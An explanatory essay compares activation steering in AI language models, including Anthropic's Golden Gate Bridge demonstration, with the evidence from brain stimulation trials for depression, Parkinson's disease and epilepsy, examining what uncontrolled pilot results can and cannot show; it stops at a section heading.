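# Activation steering of AI models and the record of brain stimulation

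## What brain stimulation and activation steering do

Brain stimulation, or neuromodulation, changes nervous activity with electricity, magnetism or ultrasound, usually to treat an illness. Its best-known surgical form dates from 1987, when doctors first relieved a Parkinson's tremor with an electrode deep in the brain. Activation steering is a much newer technique for AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher changes the text a model produces by altering some of the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without retraining the model or changing the user's question.

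Brain stimulation and activation steering both change the internal activity of a system that nobody fully understands. Brain stimulation has been tested in clinical trials for decades. Some treatments proved effective, but others that looked excellent in the first few patients later failed to outperform a comparison group. Steering has been studied for only a few years, so the record of brain stimulation is a useful guide to what can go wrong after a striking first result.

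### Four ways to stimulate the nervous system

Deep brain stimulation delivers electrical pulses inside the brain. According to *Brain Stimulation Therapies*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a surgeon drills one or two small holes in the skull, threads thin wires through them and connects the wires under the skin to a battery-powered generator in the chest. The pulses run continuously. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual starting point as about 130 pulses a second, each lasting 60 to 90 millionths of a second, at a low amplitude that the doctor raises as needed. For movement disorders, the electrodes go into the thalamus, the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus, deep structures that help control movement. For depression, one classic site is the subcallosal cingulate, a region near the midline that scans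 have shown to be overactive in patients whom drugs do not help. Changes to the settings often act quickly on movement disorders but may take weeks or months to affect psychiatric symptoms.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A clinician holds a coil against the head and sends short bursts of current through it, creating a magnetic field that passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the tissue underneath. *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain* (Siebner, Funke and colleagues, 2022) explains that this electric field can be strong enough to make neurons fire, mainly near the surface of the brain. For depression, clinicians usually stimulate the left prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, in sessions of 3 to 40 minutes, five days a week for four to six weeks. To find the right strength, they first move the coil towards the top of the head and find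 the level that makes the patient's hand twitch, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Neuromodulation*. They set the dose by testing a movement circuit because stimulating the prefrontal cortex produces no such visible sign.

Transcranial direct current stimulation is weaker still. Two electrodes on the scalp pass a steady current of 1 or 2 milliamps for 20 to 30 minutes. Lewis, Rattray and Flood (2025), in *Understanding the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation on the neurovascular unit*, note that this is too little to make a neuron fire, but it shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane and so makes firing somewhat more or less likely. Part of the current leaks away through the scalp and the fluid around the brain. Skulls and cortical folds also differ, so the same setting produces different electric fields in different people, and it can make some neurons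 under an electrode more likely to fire and others less likely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still approved a Flow Neuroscience device for treating depression at home on 8 December 2025. The editorial *US FDA approves home-delivered tDCS for treating depression* (2025) calls the approval a major regulatory milestone.

Vagus nerve stimulation acts on the brain through a nerve in the neck. A surgeon implants a generator in the chest and attaches its wire to the left vagus nerve. The generator typically sends 30 seconds of pulses every five minutes. The signals travel to a relay in the brainstem connected to regions involved in mood. Doctors developed the treatment for epilepsy, but many patients reported that their mood had improved by more than the drop in seizures would explain. Trials in depression followed, and the FDA approved the treatment for depression in 2005. Explanations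 of why it might improve mood came only after patients had reported the effect.

That account is still incomplete for all four. NIMH says it is "unclear exactly how DBS works", Siebner and colleagues write that "relatively little is known" about how the magnetic pulse engages the tissue under the coil, and Lewis and colleagues endorse an earlier complaint that the use of direct current has outpaced the reasons for it. A good deal is known at the small scale. González and colleagues describe how deep brain pulses set off impulses that run along nerve fibres in both directions and override the existing pattern. The many steps between a nerve impulse and a patient feeling less depressed are less well understood. Patients can benefit in the meantime. *Focused Modulation of Brain Activity* lists deep brain stimulation as a well-established standard of care for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor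 and dystonia.

### How clinicians test a treatment

Research on a new kind of stimulation usually starts with an open-label pilot, a small study in which patients and staff know the device is on, usually without a comparison group. If patients improve, the improvement may be real, but the pilot cannot show what caused it.

Some patients would have recovered without stimulation. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* reports that Posternak and Miller pooled studies of people with depression on waiting lists and found that symptoms fell by 10 to 15% within 2 to 20 weeks without treatment. About a fifth of the people went into remission. That share is presumably lower among patients who receive brain implants, because they have been ill for years and have tried everything else, but it is unlikely to be zero.

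Selection adds to this because symptoms fluctuate, people seek help when they feel worst, and trials admit only those above some level of severity. Suppose a patient's symptom score varies between 16 and 24, with an average of 20, and a trial takes patients at 22 or more. This patient can enter only on a bad day, and the next score will probably be lower whatever the device does, an effect called regression to the mean.

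Expectation may also affect the results. Patients who have had brain surgery, or who sit under a stimulation machine every weekday for a month, have good reason to hope, and the staff who rate their symptoms may hope too. *Role of Expectation and Beliefs on the Effects of Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that placebo effects are typically stronger with devices than with pills. The size of these effects is disputed. A systematic review cited in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* found no large placebo effects in general. It did find some when patients reported their own symptoms, especially pain, and depression trials also rely heavily on patients' reports.

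The remedy is a sham control. Researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison group that goes through the same procedure without active stimulation. For magnetic stimulation, they tilt the coil away from the head or use a shielded coil that makes the same noise. For direct current, they often ramp the current up over 10 seconds, hold it for 30 seconds so that the skin tingles, and then switch it off, whereas real treatment lasts up to 20 minutes. With an implant, both groups have the operation, but the device stays off in the comparison group. The sham has to include the operation because inserting an electrode can itself temporarily change symptoms.

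Sham stimulation works as a control only with blinding, meaning that patients, and ideally the people who rate them, do not know who is in which group. Blinding is difficult because some people can feel the difference between real and sham stimulation. In *The importance of individual beliefs in assessing treatment efficacy*, Fassi, Hochman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed four published experiments with 387 participants to test whether outcomes followed the treatment people received or the treatment they thought they had received. In one trial of magnetic stimulation, with 121 depressed patients, belief predicted improvement, and the real assignment added nothing once belief was in the statistical model. However, the researchers in that trial had asked about belief only at the end, when anyone who felt better had a reason to guess "active". In a second trial, with 52 older patients, researchers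 asked after the first week. There the real treatment did make a difference, mostly among patients who believed they were getting the sham.

Results outside depression are more reassuring. *Blinding in tDCS Studies* re-examined four memory experiments with direct current and found no evidence that participants' guesses about whether the stimulation was real affected their scores. Such beliefs probably affect people's ratings of their own mood more than their performance on a memory test. A depression trial therefore deserves some suspicion if participants could tell which treatment they received, even when it has a sham group.

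Depression trials mostly report a response rate and a remission rate. The response rate is the share of patients whose symptom score falls by a set amount, usually half. The remission rate is the share who end up with almost no symptoms, for example a score of 7 or less on the clinician-rated 17-item Hamilton scale. A patient who goes from 24 to 11 on that scale has responded but is not in remission, and one who goes from 24 to 13 has done neither. Definitions vary with the illness. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a 35% improvement conventionally counts as a response. Response rates from two trials are comparable only if both used the same threshold.

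A sponsor may stop a trial early for futility if an interim analysis suggests that the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit by continuing. A futility stop is evidence against the treatment as tested, with that target, those settings and that length of follow-up, but it doesn't establish whether another version would have worked.

### How a language model produces text

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model first turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every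 token in its vocabulary (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It typically contains 768 to 12,288 numbers, according to *Week 2*, a set of Northeastern University course notes on steering. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it receives, rather than replacing the list. This running total, called the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last, so anything a researcher adds partway through becomes part of the input to every later layer.

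Researchers can record all of these numbers exactly, which no neurologist can do with a brain, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Training adjusts billions of internal settings until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides what a given number should stand for. Each concept is spread over many numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

A steering vector is a list of numbers the same length as an activation. A researcher adds it to the model's activations at a chosen layer to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards joking or towards refusing requests. A multiplier called the steering strength controls the strength of this effect.

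### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known case of steering comes from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for meaningful directions in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a set of up to 34 million. One feature was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and also responded to pictures of the bridge.

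The researchers then held this feature at ten times the highest value they had recorded for it, in the residual stream at the model's middle layer. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and had none. Anthropic reported that with the feature turned up, the answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company put the altered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving over the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, stresses that the company neither gave the model hidden instructions to play a bridge nor retrained it, and calls the intervention "precise" and "surgical".

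Turning up the feature undoubtedly changed the model's answers, since the same question gets an ordinary answer when the feature is left alone. Patients in an open-label pilot may recover spontaneously or enroll on a bad day, but a model does neither, so the demonstration is better evidence of an effect than any such pilot. It is less clear how precise the change was. The bridge turned up in answers to almost any query, relevant or not, so the intended effect and the side effect were hard to tell apart. Setting a feature to ten times its recorded maximum also puts the model in a state that ordinary text would hardly ever produce. And the people judging the output knew which feature they had turned up. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), describes the early experiments as qualitative: researchers turned features up and down and looked at whether the output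 changed in intuitive ways.

Successful steering also did not settle what the feature was doing inside the model. Templeton and colleagues took the steering results as compelling evidence that they had interpreted their features correctly, but conceded that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The bridge feature was also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so its name is only approximate.

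### The question

Brain stimulation and activation steering can both clearly change behaviour even when the mechanism is poorly understood. The change can still be useful, as it is for patients with Parkinson's disease, but not knowing the mechanism limits what one can infer about reliability, side effects and behaviour in new conditions. A doctor may not know whether the next patient will respond to the same settings, what else the current is changing, or whether the benefit will last outside the clinic. Similarly, a researcher may not know whether a steering vector works on untested prompts, how it affects the model's other abilities, or whether a laboratory result will hold once the model is in use.

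## Deep brain stimulation for depression, from the first six patients to the controlled trials

In 2005 a team in Toronto reported that deep brain stimulation had helped four of six severely depressed patients for whom other treatments had failed. A manufacturer later paid for a controlled trial of the same treatment in 90 patients, and those with the device on did hardly better than those with it off. Researchers still disagree about whether the treatment doesn't work or the trial tested it badly. De Quevedo (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*, calls the treatment "one of the most promising but controversial approaches in the field".

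### Why the subcallosal cingulate

The choice of target came from brain scans. Helen Mayberg, the neurologist who led the Toronto study, and other researchers had found that the subcallosal cingulate is overactive in depression and becomes more active when healthy people feel sad. Its activity falls in patients who recover, whether they were treated with antidepressant drugs, electroconvulsive therapy or surgery. The region also connects to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which help regulate sleep and appetite, and to frontal areas involved in motivation and memory, so a fault there could plausibly produce many of the symptoms of depression. Surgeons had already destroyed tissue in the area to treat patients whom drugs did not help, according to the review *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*.

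The idea of using an electrode came from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, where high-frequency stimulation of overactive circuits relieves symptoms. Mayberg told Emory Report that the team reasoned that if stimulation worked in illnesses with a well-established circuit fault, it might also work on "this apparent depression circuit". They expected stimulation to quiet the region.

This reasoning has a gap, because a region whose activity falls whenever patients recover may be driving the depression or may only be responding to it, as a temperature falls when an infection clears. Quieting the region would help only if it was driving the depression. Scans of recovering patients could not show which was true, so the team had to try quieting the region.

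### The first six patients

*Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Mayberg, Lozano and colleagues, 2005) reports operations on three men and three women. All six had tried at least four treatments without success, and five had received electroconvulsive therapy. The surgeons put an electrode on each side of the brain, in the white matter (bundles of nerve fibres) next to the overactive grey matter, which contains the cell bodies.

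The patients were awake during surgery. The team raised the voltage at one contact after another without telling them which was live, and all six spontaneously described sudden changes, such as calm, a brighter room or the "disappearance of the void". They reported no such changes at zero volts. The team chose the contact for each patient based on these reactions and more test sessions over the following days. They then sent the patients home with the device off, switched it on a week later and made small weekly adjustments for about a month.

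After six months with no change in medication, four of the six patients had at least halved their scores on the Hamilton depression scale, from 29 to 5, 29 to 9, 26 to 6 and 25 to 12. The other two went from 22 to 15 and from 24 to 23.

The result depended very much on when the patients were assessed. By the same definition, two of the six were responding after one month, five after two, three after three and five after four, so the published figure would have been five of six if the study had ended two months earlier. One man's score fell from 22 to 9 by the fourth month, then rose to 15.

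The psychiatrist who rated the patients did not know the current settings. After six months, Mayberg and colleagues also turned the device off, under blinded conditions, in the patient who had done best. Over four weeks that patient's score rose from 5 to 10, still far below the original 29, but energy and initiative faded. Both recovered within about a week of the device going back on. The team took this as evidence that stimulation caused the improvement. It is reasonable evidence for an effect on energy but weaker evidence for an effect on depression, since most of the improvement remained while the device was off. It also comes from only one patient. The team acknowledged that the study was small and had no sham surgery or systematic placebo group.

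The scans partly supported the theory. Before surgery, the five patients the team scanned had more blood flow in the region than five healthy volunteers, and after three months of stimulation it had dropped. But the two patients who did not respond had started with the same overactivity, so the abnormality that led the team to this target did not predict who would benefit from stimulation.

Six patients are also too few to pin down a response rate. Four of six is 67%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. To find the lower end, one looks for the true rate at which four or more of six patients would respond only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the probability of four or more responders is

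15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶,

which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.22. The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would respond 2.5% of the time, about 0.96. So the pilot was compatible with a treatment after which nearly everyone recovers and with one after which roughly a fifth do. The interval allows only for the luck of which six patients took part. It makes no allowance for hope, natural recovery or the effects of surgery.

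### Larger groups, still without a control

The Toronto team added 14 patients and reported on all 20 in *Subcallosal Cingulate Gyrus Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. At six months, 12 had responded, and seven of those were essentially well. The new evidence came from the 14 added patients, eight of whom (57%) responded. This was a respectable replication, though again all the patients knew they were getting the treatment.

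*Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Unipolar and Bipolar Depression* (Holtzheimer, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) reports on 17 patients treated at Emory University in Atlanta, where Mayberg had moved. The team began with four weeks of sham stimulation. They told patients that chance would decide whether the device was on, but left it off for everybody. Average scores fell by 3.3 points between the baseline and the end of this phase. Among the 11 patients also assessed just after surgery, about half of the fall seemed to have happened before the sham phase began. Fourteen of the 17 guessed correctly that they were on sham, because they did not feel much better.

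With the device on, 7 of 17 patients (41%) had responded after 24 weeks, 5 of 14 (36%) after a year and 11 of 12 (92%) after two years. The two-year figure became well known, but it excludes the other five patients, who had not yet reached two years. Doctors could also change drugs and psychotherapy after the first 24 weeks, so stimulation was no longer the only thing that had changed.

The Emory team had also planned to switch the device off in every patient after 24 weeks, while telling them that it might still be on. The first three patients all relapsed within two weeks. They did not improve at once when the team restarted stimulation, and some became more suicidal, so the team abandoned this part of the study. Three relapses out of three are unlikely to be a coincidence, and they remain some of the better evidence that stimulation had an effect. But sudden withdrawal may itself be harmful,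 and the raters knew that the device was off.

The benefits seemed to last. Crowell, Riva-Posse and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Outcomes of Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, followed 28 patients for four to eight years and found that the response rate stayed at 50% or more. These patients had typically been depressed for years without relief, and such depression seldom lifts for long, so their lasting improvement is the best argument for taking the uncontrolled results seriously. We still have to guess how the same patients would have done with the same surgery and attention but the stimulator turned off.

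### The subcallosal trial

St. Jude Medical, which made the device, sponsored a trial to find out. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer, Husain and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan for 201 patients at up to 20 hospitals. Two weeks after surgery, a computer assigned two-thirds of the patients to active stimulation and one-third to sham for six months. At each hospital, only the person programming the device knew which group each patient was in.

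The researchers defined response as a fall of at least 40% on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, another depression scale that clinicians fill in, with no worsening in general functioning. This threshold was easier to meet than the usual 50%, but they averaged the scores from months four, five and six, so one good month was not enough to count as a response.

Surgeons had operated on 90 patients when the trial stopped. Twelve of the 60 patients on active stimulation (20%) had responded, as had 5 of the 30 on sham (17%).

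The company stopped the trial even though the estimated chance of success was above the protocol's cutoff for futility, so most accounts are slightly misleading when they say it stopped for futility. The US regulator had required an interim analysis, and the protocol called for stopping if the chance of eventual success was below 10%, but allowed the company to stop above that too. The analysis put the chance at 17%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in neurocritic (2017), *BROADEN Trial of DBS for Treatment-Resistant Depression No Better than Sham*. Even that estimate was generous, because the statisticians had assumed that future patients would respond at rates midway between the planned ones and those seen so far. That works out at about 30% against 19%, a much bigger gap than the trial had found.

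The trial's planners had expected 40% of patients on active stimulation to respond, but only 20% did. In the sham group 17% responded, close to the 18.5% they had expected, so the trial did not fail because of a high placebo response, a common reason depression trials fail.

### What 20% against 17% can exclude

The difference between the groups is 3.3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60 + 0.167 × 0.833 / 30) ≈ 0.085,

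or 8.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 13 points in favour of sham to 20 points in favour of stimulation.

The planners had hoped for a difference of 21.5 points, which lies just outside the interval. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a benefit that large, at least with this procedure and after six months, but it does not exclude a benefit of 10 or 15 points. A 15-point benefit would mean one extra responder for about every seven operations, and some patients with no other options might well accept those odds.

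The trial was also unlikely to detect a benefit of that size. If stimulation really raised the response rate from 17% to 32%, a trial with 60 patients on stimulation and 30 on sham would produce a statistically significant result only about 31% of the time, calculated by the method the planners used to set the trial's size. Even with the 159 patients they had wanted to analyse, the chance would have been about 52%.

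Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between this trial and the earlier studies. If the true response rate with stimulation were 20%, a series of 20 patients would include 12 or more responders about once in 10,000 times. At 32%, the top of the confidence interval for the active group, it would happen about once in 100. The earlier studies had also used the stricter threshold for response. More likely explanations are differences in the patients, differences in how doctors delivered the treatment, or the effect of everyone knowing that the device was on.

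### A second failure

Another team had tested a different site, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, which lies among fibres connecting the frontal lobes with deeper regions involved in reward. The early results looked similar to those for the subcallosal cingulate. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Idlett-Ali, Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reports that among patients who knew they were getting stimulation, 53% had responded after a year and 71% at longest follow-up.

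In *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation*, Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 30 patients to active or sham stimulation for 16 weeks. Three of 15 responded on active stimulation and 2 of 14 on sham. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference in response rates runs from about 22 points in favour of sham to 33 in favour of stimulation, so the trial alone rules out very little. After two years, when all the patients had been receiving stimulation openly, only about a quarter were responding, so more time did not bring the response rate at this brain site close to the pilot's.

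### Why the subcallosal trial may have failed

In 2015, after the sponsor had closed the trial but before its results appeared, *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* argued that researchers still had to determine the precise surgical target, which patients to treat and how long a response takes. Each of these has since been offered as an explanation for the trial's failure.

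**The six-month controlled phase was too short, as patients kept improving after it ended.** In the later open-label period, 38 of 77 patients were responders, according to the review *Subcallosal Cingulate Cortex Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Sobstyl, Kupryjaniuk and colleagues, 2022). One possible mechanism for a slow effect is the growth of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, which takes time. *Deep brain stimulation induces white matter remodeling* reports that in macaques, stimulation beside the subcallosal cingulate increased the myelin in a nearby fibre bundle.

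I would not put much weight on the 38 of 77 who responded, because by then everyone was receiving stimulation, doctors could change medication, and a patient needed only one good visit to count as a responder. Counting the 13 missing patients as non-responders would lower the rate to 42%. This explanation also has to account for the patients who started on sham, who showed no significant benefit after six months of active stimulation following the controlled phase. That result is compatible with a much slower effect, but hard to reconcile with one that usually appears within six months.

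**Doctors may have used the wrong contacts or settings.** The Toronto team chose contacts by watching how each patient reacted, while experts in the trial chose them from scans and surgeons did no test stimulation during the operation. If a patient was not improving, the programmer raised the current in fixed steps from 4 to 6 to 8 milliamps and then added a second contact. Doctors could not change the settings after ten weeks. The researchers point out that patients improved more after the first year, when doctors had more freedom to adjust the device, but their other treatments could also change then.

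The Emory study makes it unlikely that rigid programming alone explains the fall to 20%. The Emory team also chose contacts from scans and raised the current in similar steps up to 8 milliamps, and 41% of patients responded within 24 weeks. The procedures were not identical, since the Emory doctors could switch contacts and had done test stimulation in 12 of the 17 operations.

The patients may have been too ill to respond. Their current episode of depression had lasted about 12 years on average, compared with about five in earlier studies. A longer illness is plausibly harder to reverse, so the treatment could work in patients with shorter episodes but not in those with longer ones. Among the first six patients, one who had been depressed for ten years responded and one who had been depressed for three did not, so their results neither support this explanation nor count against it. A proper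 test would compare patients with short and long episodes in the same trial.

Stimulation may have little or no effect on depression. This explanation fits the controlled comparison best. The later improvement would then come from the natural course of the illness, changes in other treatment and years of close attention from a specialist team. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the three Emory patients who relapsed when the team switched off their stimulation, and with the results of a Dutch trial that used a different design.

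### Finding the settings first

In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Ventral Anterior Limb of the Internal Capsule for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) implanted electrodes in 25 patients, close to the site that Dougherty and colleagues had used. They reversed the usual order by spending up to a year adjusting the settings, with everyone aware that the device was on, before comparing active stimulation with sham. Ten patients (40%) responded during the adjustment period. Sixteen of the 25, including nine responders, then received active and sham stimulation in random order, with neither patients nor raters knowing which was which. The average Hamilton score was 13.6 on active stimulation and 23.1 on sham.

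The 9.5-point difference is large, and each patient served as their own comparison. This is the best controlled evidence that deep brain stimulation can affect depression, and it suggests that the two American trials may have randomised patients too early.

However, the trial only shows what happens when people who have had stimulation for up to a year lose it, and some of the worsening may be a reaction to withdrawal. Patients who felt their symptoms return could also guess that the device was off, and expecting to get worse may have made them worse. A doctor advising a new patient needs to know how many people improve with stimulation compared with people who never receive it, which this design cannot measure. The comparable evidence for the subcallosal site is thinner. A crossover trial listed in *Neuromodulation Treatments of Pathological Anxiety* compared three months of stimulation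 with three months without it in only five patients, all of whom had already reached remission.

### From a region to crossing fibres

Researchers originally aimed to quiet overactive grey matter with the subcallosal electrodes, although surgeons had placed them in white matter from the start. Mayberg and colleagues mentioned in 2005 that the current might act directly on fibres passing through the area, and over the next decade this became the main theory.

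Tractography made it possible to study the fibres. It uses MRI to estimate where bundles of nerve fibres run, based on the fact that water in the brain moves more easily along fibres than across them. Researchers then model how far the current spreads from the electrode to work out which bundles it reaches. A study summarised by NEJM Clinician did this for 16 patients, of whom six had responded after six months and 12 after two years. In all the responders, the current reached the same set of pathways, including those to the medial frontal cortex and along the cingulate.

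This offered a new explanation for the failed trial. Holtzheimer, Husain and colleagues found that the surgeons had placed the electrodes accurately and that placement did not differ between patients who eventually responded and those who did not. But they had measured accuracy against an anatomical landmark. Fiber bundles follow different paths in different people, so an electrode could sit where the surgeon intended and still miss an important bundle.

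The explanation came from looking back at who had recovered, so it needed a test in new patients. Riva-Posse and colleagues used tractography to plan surgery for 11 people. Sobstyl and colleagues report that 82% had responded after a year and 55% were in remission. That is nine responders out of 11, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 98%. The response rate was much higher than the 36% at one year in the earlier Emory study, but that study treated different patients at a different time. As with the first six patients, everyone also knew that the device was on, which weakens the result as evidence that stimulation works.

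The latest study, published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in October 2026, links sustained improvement to three pathways. Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Brain Pathways Linked to Sustained Improvement* (2026) lists them as the cingulum bundle, the forceps minor, and the medial uncinate fasciculus together with the ventral amygdalofugal pathway. Broadly, they connect the stimulated area with the rest of the cingulate, the frontal lobes of both hemispheres, and the amygdala and neighbouring regions. The finding helps in deciding where to put the electrode, but it is a correlation among people who all received stimulation, so it cannot show how much of their improvement the stimulation caused.

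It is also unclear what each pathway contributes. According to the abstract of *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation evokes two distinct*, good outcomes are associated with activation of the white matter, which produces a recognisable electrical response in the cortex, but researchers did not know which of the many nearby pathways was driving that response. The team tried to stimulate the forceps minor and the cingulum bundle separately in seven patients. Knowing which fibres an electrode reaches is an advance on knowing which region it sits beside, but researchers still cannot explain how activating those fibres relieves depression.

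The theory of where to stimulate has therefore improved faster than the controlled evidence. Sobstyl and colleagues pooled 12 subcallosal studies and found a response rate of 57%, but their table lists the failed trial's 48% response rate from open-label follow-up rather than the 20% from its controlled phase. The pooled figure mostly describes people who knew they were receiving stimulation. The controlled evidence consists of the two negative American trials, the positive Dutch trial and a few smaller studies. None of the three main trials used tractography to place the electrodes.

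Abbott, which bought St. Jude Medical in 2017, began a new randomised, sham-controlled trial of subcallosal stimulation, called TRANSCEND, in 2024. The Dutch group also has a new trial under way, according to the declarations in Runia, Mol and colleagues' *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression*. Small uncontrolled studies continue to produce striking results. In November 2026 a Zhejiang University team announced that five of six patients had gone into remission with an implant that adjusts itself to brain activity (Inside BCI, *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients*, 2026). With six patients, the 95% confidence interval for that remission rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

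## Which other forms of brain stimulation held up in controlled trials

Controlled trials of deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease confirmed what doctors had seen in the first patients, whose improvement had led researchers to try it in depression. A controlled trial in epilepsy was also positive. Magnetic stimulation has helped depressed patients in most trials but not all. Trials of direct current stimulation, vagus nerve stimulation and a stimulation treatment for stroke have mostly been disappointing.

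### Parkinson's disease and tremor

The INTREPID trial tested deep brain stimulation in 160 Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus (Vitek, Jain and colleagues, 2020, *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation with a multiple independent constant current-controlled device in Parkinson's disease*). For 12 weeks, 121 patients received normal stimulation and 39 received pulses too weak to help, without knowing which they were getting. Patients recorded in diaries how many hours a day they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. Those on normal stimulation gained about three more of these hours a day than the others (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7).

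The effect also shows when doctors switch the device on and off. *Deep-Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus or the Pars Interna of the Globus Pallidus in Parkinson's Disease* (2001) reports a double-blind test of this three months after surgery. The median motor score was 49% better with subthalamic stimulation on than off, and 37% better with stimulation of the globus pallidus.

For tremor, the most useful comparison is with thalamotomy, the operation that stimulation replaced, in which surgeons destroy a small part of the thalamus. In *A Comparison of Continuous Thalamic Stimulation and Thalamotomy for Suppression of Severe Tremor*, Schuurman, Bosch and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 68 patients to stimulation or thalamotomy. Tremor stopped completely or almost completely in 30 of 33 patients after stimulation and in 27 of 34 after thalamotomy. The trial had no sham group,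 but severe tremor of this kind very rarely disappears by itself.

Doctors achieved all this without knowing how the pulses work. They first assumed that fast pulses silence the target, since stimulating it had much the same effect as destroying it. Neumann, Horn and Kühn, in *Insights and opportunities for deep brain stimulation as a brain circuit intervention*, report that neurons near the electrode do fall silent for periods, and that these silences can predict how much a patient benefits. An influential alternative theory is that the benefit comes from impulses that travel backwards along nerve fibres to the cortex. But in a monkey experiment, that activity faded while the improvement in movement lasted, and it did not appear with stimulation of the globus pallidus, which helped about as much.

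Surgeons had good evidence about where to intervene. They had treated tremor for decades by destroying tissue in the thalamus, and during those operations they used electrical pulses to check their position. The 1987 treatment grew out of the observation that pulses at around 100 a second stopped the tremor immediately.

The evidence on the subthalamic nucleus came from monkeys. The drug MPTP kills the dopamine-producing cells that die in Parkinson's disease and leaves monkeys slow, stiff and shaky. It also leads to overactivity in the subthalamic nucleus. *Reversal of Experimental Parkinsonism by Lesions of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (Bergman, Wichmann and DeLong, 1990) reported that destroying the nucleus eased all the main movement problems on the opposite side of the body, which showed that the overactivity helped cause the symptoms. Researchers had no comparable experiment for the subcallosal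 cingulate in depression. They knew mainly that its activity fell as patients recovered.

### Epilepsy

Stimulation of the anterior thalamus for epilepsy also held up in a controlled trial, although it has no immediate effect that a surgeon can watch for. *Electrical stimulation of the anterior nucleus of thalamus for treatment of refractory epilepsy* (Fisher, Salanova and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that implanted electrodes in 110 patients whose seizures persisted despite medication. For three months, half of the patients had the device on and half had it off, without knowing which. By the end, the median seizure count had fallen by 40% with stimulation and by 15% without it.

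The result was weaker than in Parkinson's disease. The clearest difference between the groups came only in the third month, and patients on stimulation more often reported depression and memory problems. After two years the median reduction had reached 56%, but by then every patient knew they were receiving stimulation. The FDA did not approve the treatment until 2018.

### Magnetic stimulation for depression

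The trial behind the first US clearance of magnetic stimulation narrowly missed its main goal. *Efficacy and Safety of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in the Acute Treatment of Major Depression* (O'Reardon, Solvason and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of 301 patients who were taking no antidepressants. After four weeks, the difference between real and sham stimulation on the Montgomery-Åsberg depression scale had a p-value of 0.057, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. After six weeks, 24% of patients given real stimulation had responded, compared with 12% of those given sham.

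A second, publicly funded trial was clearly positive. George, Lisanby and colleagues (2010), in *Daily Left Prefrontal Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Therapy for Major Depressive Disorder*, used a sham that imitated the tapping sensation on the scalp. Among 190 patients, the remission rate was 14% with real stimulation and 5% with sham. A later trial in 164 US veterans found almost no difference. Yesavage, Fairchild and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Treatment-Resistant Major Depression in US Veterans*, reported remission in 41% of the active group and 37% of the sham group. Both rates were higher than the corresponding rates in the two earlier trials.

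Researchers have tested magnetic stimulation often, and it probably helps with depression, though the typical benefit over sham is modest. *Antidepressant outcomes of high-frequency repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS) with F8-coil* (Gellersen and Kedzior, 2019) cites an analysis that included more than 50 sham-controlled trials of the standard coil and ranked it among the most effective non-invasive methods.

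Gellersen and Kedzior also list results for a different coil, meant to reach deeper into the brain. In five small open-label studies that gave response rates after ten sessions, 14 of 54 patients responded, with rates ranging from 0% to 50% across studies. In the one sham-controlled trial, 13 of 89 patients (15%) in the active group had responded at the same point, less than a third of the highest open-label rate.

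### A better-informed target

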